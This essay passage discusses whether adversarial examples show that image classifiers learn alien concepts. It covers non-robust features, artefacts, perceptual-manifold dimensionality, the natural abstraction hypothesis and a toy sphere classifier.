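The Gibbs phenomenon is a closer parallel. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum of the first five waves overshoots to 1.18 just after the jump. With 125 waves the peak is still 1.18, but it is 25 times closer to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there. Buckner notes that the overshoot in a heartbeat recording could help time the beats, but could cause a serious error if someone used the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

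Neural networks do produce artefacts. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures until researchers traced the patterns to how the networks enlarged images.

The relabelling results are compatible with Buckner's proposal, since they show that the patterns predict labels but not why they do. The experiment worked across five architectures, which suggests that the patterns are not artefacts of a single network. But all five were convolutional networks trained with labels, so they could share artefacts. Buckner recommends triangulation, which means analysing the same data with very different methods and putting more trust in patterns that keep appearing.

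By that test, the existing evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained with and without labels, as one would expect if the patterns were artefacts of one kind of training. Yin and colleagues found faint high-frequency patterns in the photographs themselves, but these could come from cameras or image compression rather than the objects.

Buckner connects the problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. Goodman asked why we should expect emeralds to stay green when the observations fit both descriptions equally well. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice features that had proved reliable. People don't notice non-robust features, but Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon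 our intuitive sense of similarity wherever something else predicted better.

One of Goh's constructions mixes a robust feature with an irrelevant fragile one. Buckner compares this mixture to "grue" and regards it as a likely artefact. But as Engstrom and colleagues argued, such mixtures cannot explain the permuted-label results, so any artefacts behind those results must be of another kind.

Buckner also sees reasons not to dismiss the patterns. Many animals and some people have four kinds of colour-detecting cell instead of three, and they see contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to everyone else. These contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to the bird's mate. Artefacts are also hard to define. If an artefact is an unwanted effect of processing, the same overshoot is an artefact for someone measuring voltage and a useful signal for someone timing heartbeats. In a later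 paper on comparing networks with people, Buckner (2021) offered four rebuttals, one of which was that networks' verdicts on adversarial examples may be correct.

The artefact proposal weakens the moral of the Erm story more than it weakens the argument's conclusion. If a gab is an artefact, the Nets have not discovered something about 4s that humans overlooked, but their category would still rest on something that people don't use.

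### Whether people cannot use them

People may use a feature even if changing it doesn't affect how they classify an image. Someone who recognizes a dog by its outline, ears and fur will give the same answer when only the fur's texture changes, but may still have been using the texture. So Ilyas and colleagues are too quick to expect people to rely only on robust features just because the perturbations they consider don't affect how people classify images.

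This would fit the proposal by Springer and colleagues that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns. Menn and Lee (2022) likewise argue in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* that perturbations contain information that people can recognize. In the behavioural experiments, even very small perturbations also biased people's choices slightly, although the bias may come from faint changes in robust features.

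So it is safer to claim that people rely on these patterns far less than standard networks do. The difference is then one of degree, at least for some features. A network that gives more weight to the texture of a dog's nose than to the dog's outline is using cues that people also use, but weighting them differently.

### Whether explanations can be both faithful and meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues claim that explanations can be both faithful and meaningful only if training changes. They argue that an explanation of a standard network's answer either includes the non-robust features, which people will not fully understand, or leaves them out and misdescribes how the network reached its answer.

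Andrew Ilyas, the paper's first author, started an online discussion in which a reader suggested that robust features contribute most of a model's accuracy. The reader asked whether an explanation that is unfaithful 10% of the time might still be worthwhile. Ilyas doubted that the results supported the suggestion about accuracy, because they came from a classifier that had access only to robust features.

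Such a percentage can also mislead, as the toy problem's worked example shows. An explanation that mentions only the strong feature correctly predicts the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer on 95% of ordinary inputs. Yet the weak features nearly always determine that answer, so the explanation leaves out most of the reason for it. When an attacker reverses the weak features, the explanation correctly predicts the answer only about 6% of the time. It may be enough for someone who wants to know what the classifier will usually do, but not how it could fail.

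People can understand some things they cannot see, contrary to another assumption behind the dilemma. Yin and colleagues made faint patterns visible by amplifying them, and scientists routinely explain things using quantities that nobody perceives. Buckner notes that an intuitive grasp is only one mark of a good explanation, along with precision, accuracy and fit with background theory. In the toy problem, the classifier can be described briefly and faithfully as mostly using the average of the weak features. It is unknown whether image networks can be described that briefly. The dilemma is real if their answers depend on thousands of patterns with nothing simple in common.

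A related puzzle concerns counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have produced a different answer. A bank might tell an applicant that its model would have approved the loan if her income had been £5,000 higher. In the simplest form, the method looks for the smallest change that moves input $x$ to answer $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = t.$$

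A counterfactual explanation shows how a small change to the input, such as a higher income on a loan application, would have changed a model's decision. An attacker can search for a small change in the same way to make a model misclassify an image. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* that the two procedures are formally equivalent, and trace the difference to semantics. A loan applicant knows what income is, but a tiny adjustment to thousands of pixel values means nothing to her.

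This partly supports Ilyas and colleagues. The smallest change that alters a robust network's answer is often visible, so adversarial training can turn an attack into something like an explanation. But the explanation is of the robust network, and it does little to show why a standard network made a particular decision.

### The images that a network accepts as a cat

Instead of asking which features a network uses, Salvatore and colleagues ask which images it accepts. They define its perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

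$$\left\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c\,|\,x) > 0.9\right\}.$$

To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's probability for the class exceeds 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in all $D$ directions, the ratio is $D$. With two directions whose variances are 1 and 0.01, it is only 1.02.

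| Network and images | Pixel values | Ratio for photographs | Ratio for the network's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment.

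They propose that this gap causes adversarial examples. A random point in a room is usually closer to a large sheet than to a thin wire. Similarly, if the images that a network classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, one of them will lie close to any picture of a dog. In their toy model, where these images form an ellipsoid in CIFAR-10's pixel space, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. The expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

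This predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from a standard network to the leading entries on RobustBench. The average squared distance from a noise image to the manifold rose from nearly zero to about 600 as the dimension fell.

The samples also became more recognizable, but only at the lowest dimensions. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 for the ten classes, and all its samples looked like noise. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, and its ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80.

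Part of this correlation probably follows from the method. A standard network labels a noise image "cat" after only a tiny change, so the sample keeps nearly all of its original noise, which varies equally in every direction. A robust network requires a larger change, which replaces more of the noise. The dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, so the experiment doesn't show that lowering it would make a network robust.

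The confidence cut-offs are also a problem. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the test photographs they classify correctly, so a cut-off of 0.9 excludes many ordinary pictures. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, although real photographs score about 0.3 against a simple caption. In a test with full-size images, CLIP's manifold for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom". The measured dimension evidently depends little on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

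The comparison with people depends on using photographs to represent everything a person would call a cat. But a cat photograph with faint noise added still shows a cat, whichever way the noise shifts each pixel. In strict geometric terms, the human category therefore also extends in all 3,072 directions.

The participation ratio is less affected by this objection, because directions with little variation hardly count. Suppose photographs of cats have a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value and vary equally in ten directions. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would raise their ratio only from 10 to 10.8. But most people would still see a cat if it filled a quarter of the image and the rest was random static. Under the same assumptions, a collection of such pictures would have a ratio of about 230, close to that of the most robust networks.

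The figure of 10 to 20 is therefore too low for the human category, and nobody has measured the correct figure. The samples are better evidence of a mismatch, since even fairly robust networks confidently label images as "cat" when people see only noise in them.

### Whether learning systems converge on shared abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, often discussed in AI alignment, suggests a more optimistic view. It holds that systems that learn to predict the world will tend to form the same abstractions as people, because some ways of summarizing the world are useful to any predictor. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* credits John Maxwell with separating two versions. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that people and machines will converge on one definitive abstraction. The useful abstraction hypothesis is only that the number of useful abstractions is small, so a system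 that learns many of them will probably learn ours.

The experiments with non-robust features count against the unique version, at least for image classifiers, because networks with the same labels and architecture can use different patterns depending on how they are trained. The useful version has more support. Standard networks seem to learn many of the features people use, even if they weight them differently than people do. For example, after all the encoders had trained on people's similarity judgements, a standard CLIP encoder predicted such judgements as well as the robust ones did.

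*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis, imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms an abstraction for "blue", this hardly counts against the hypothesis, because the camera obviously causes the difference. A defender could say the same about patterns too faint for human eyes. But if every mismatch can be attributed to different inputs, the hypothesis no longer predicts that a network trained on photographs will share human categories.

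A comment under *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* describes another possible cause of mismatch. A system that learned to play Go may have settled on the simpler of two abstractions because it takes less memory and because the large ring-shaped groups of stones that would expose the difference are rare. A reply agrees that this weakens the claim that convergence is automatic, but says the system almost learned a natural abstraction without making it robust. On this view, an adversarial example reveals an approximation that fails in unusual cases.

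*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, discusses whether better training can remove such failures. The concern is that a network that seems to recognize birds may have learned a "squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes obvious non-birds. The essay describes a 2018 disagreement between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to always leave "weird squiggles" that more computing power could not remove. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly mainly takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would then probably work.

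The essay cautiously favours Christiano, because image changes designed with robust networks also change what people see. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has kept rising since with more data and computation, which also supports him. But these gains are for small perturbations of photographs. The most robust networks still accept many noise images, and the robust models that Reznik and colleagues targeted matched people's judgements only at chance on images far from any photograph. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that adversarial training assumes every image within a certain distance of a labelled one deserves the same label, so it cannot help where nobody knows the right labels in advance.

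### Sensitivities, boundaries and concepts

Two observers can respond to different cues and still share a category. One birdwatcher may identify a warbler by its song and another by its plumage, but they have the same species in mind if each accepts the other's evidence. The argument for alien concepts relies on inferring a network's categories from what it responds to. Non-robust features and metamers both show that networks and people differ in sensitivity. In the case of metamers, the network ignores something that people notice. Neither difference is enough by itself to establish which objects belong to a category.

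Two observers with different boundaries classify some images differently, but ordinary tests can miss even a large difference between boundaries. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether points lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet its boundary was wrong along most of its axes.

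A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier answers "outer sphere" whenever

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i^2 > 1.$$

The classifier is right everywhere only if every weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. If there are 500 dimensions, and half the weights are 0.4 and half are 1.2, every weight is outside this range. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average weight, 0.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. For a random point on the outer sphere, it is close to 1.35. Both values are about eight standard deviations from the threshold, so random tests would practically never find an error. But for a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis with weight 1.2, the sum is 1.2, and the classifier puts the point on the wrong sphere.

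This classifier labels almost every point correctly, but it has not learned the simple rule that separates the spheres. Adversarial examples on photographs may likewise come from networks that approximate a human category well but imperfectly. If so, calling the network's category alien adds little, unless its errors consistently follow some other rule.

A difference in concepts would go further than either of these. People use the concept of a cat for more than sorting pictures. They know that a shaved cat is still a cat and a lifelike toy is not, and they revise a first impression when they learn more. Zhou and Firestone, as Buckner summarizes them, suggest that networks never learned to distinguish what something resembles from what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier with ten labels cannot express this distinction, because its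 probabilities must add up to 1 even when the picture shows none of the ten objects. When it confidently labels noise "cat", the label may mean only that the image fits its cat category better than its truck or frog category.

Experiments with such classifiers can reveal unfamiliar sensitivities and misplaced boundaries, but they don't test most of what having a concept of a cat involves, so they cannot show that a network has an alien one. Systems that can discuss a picture as well as label it allow a more direct test. Researchers could test whether such a system withdraws the answer "cat" when told that the animal is a toy, and keeps it when told that someone has shaved off the fur.
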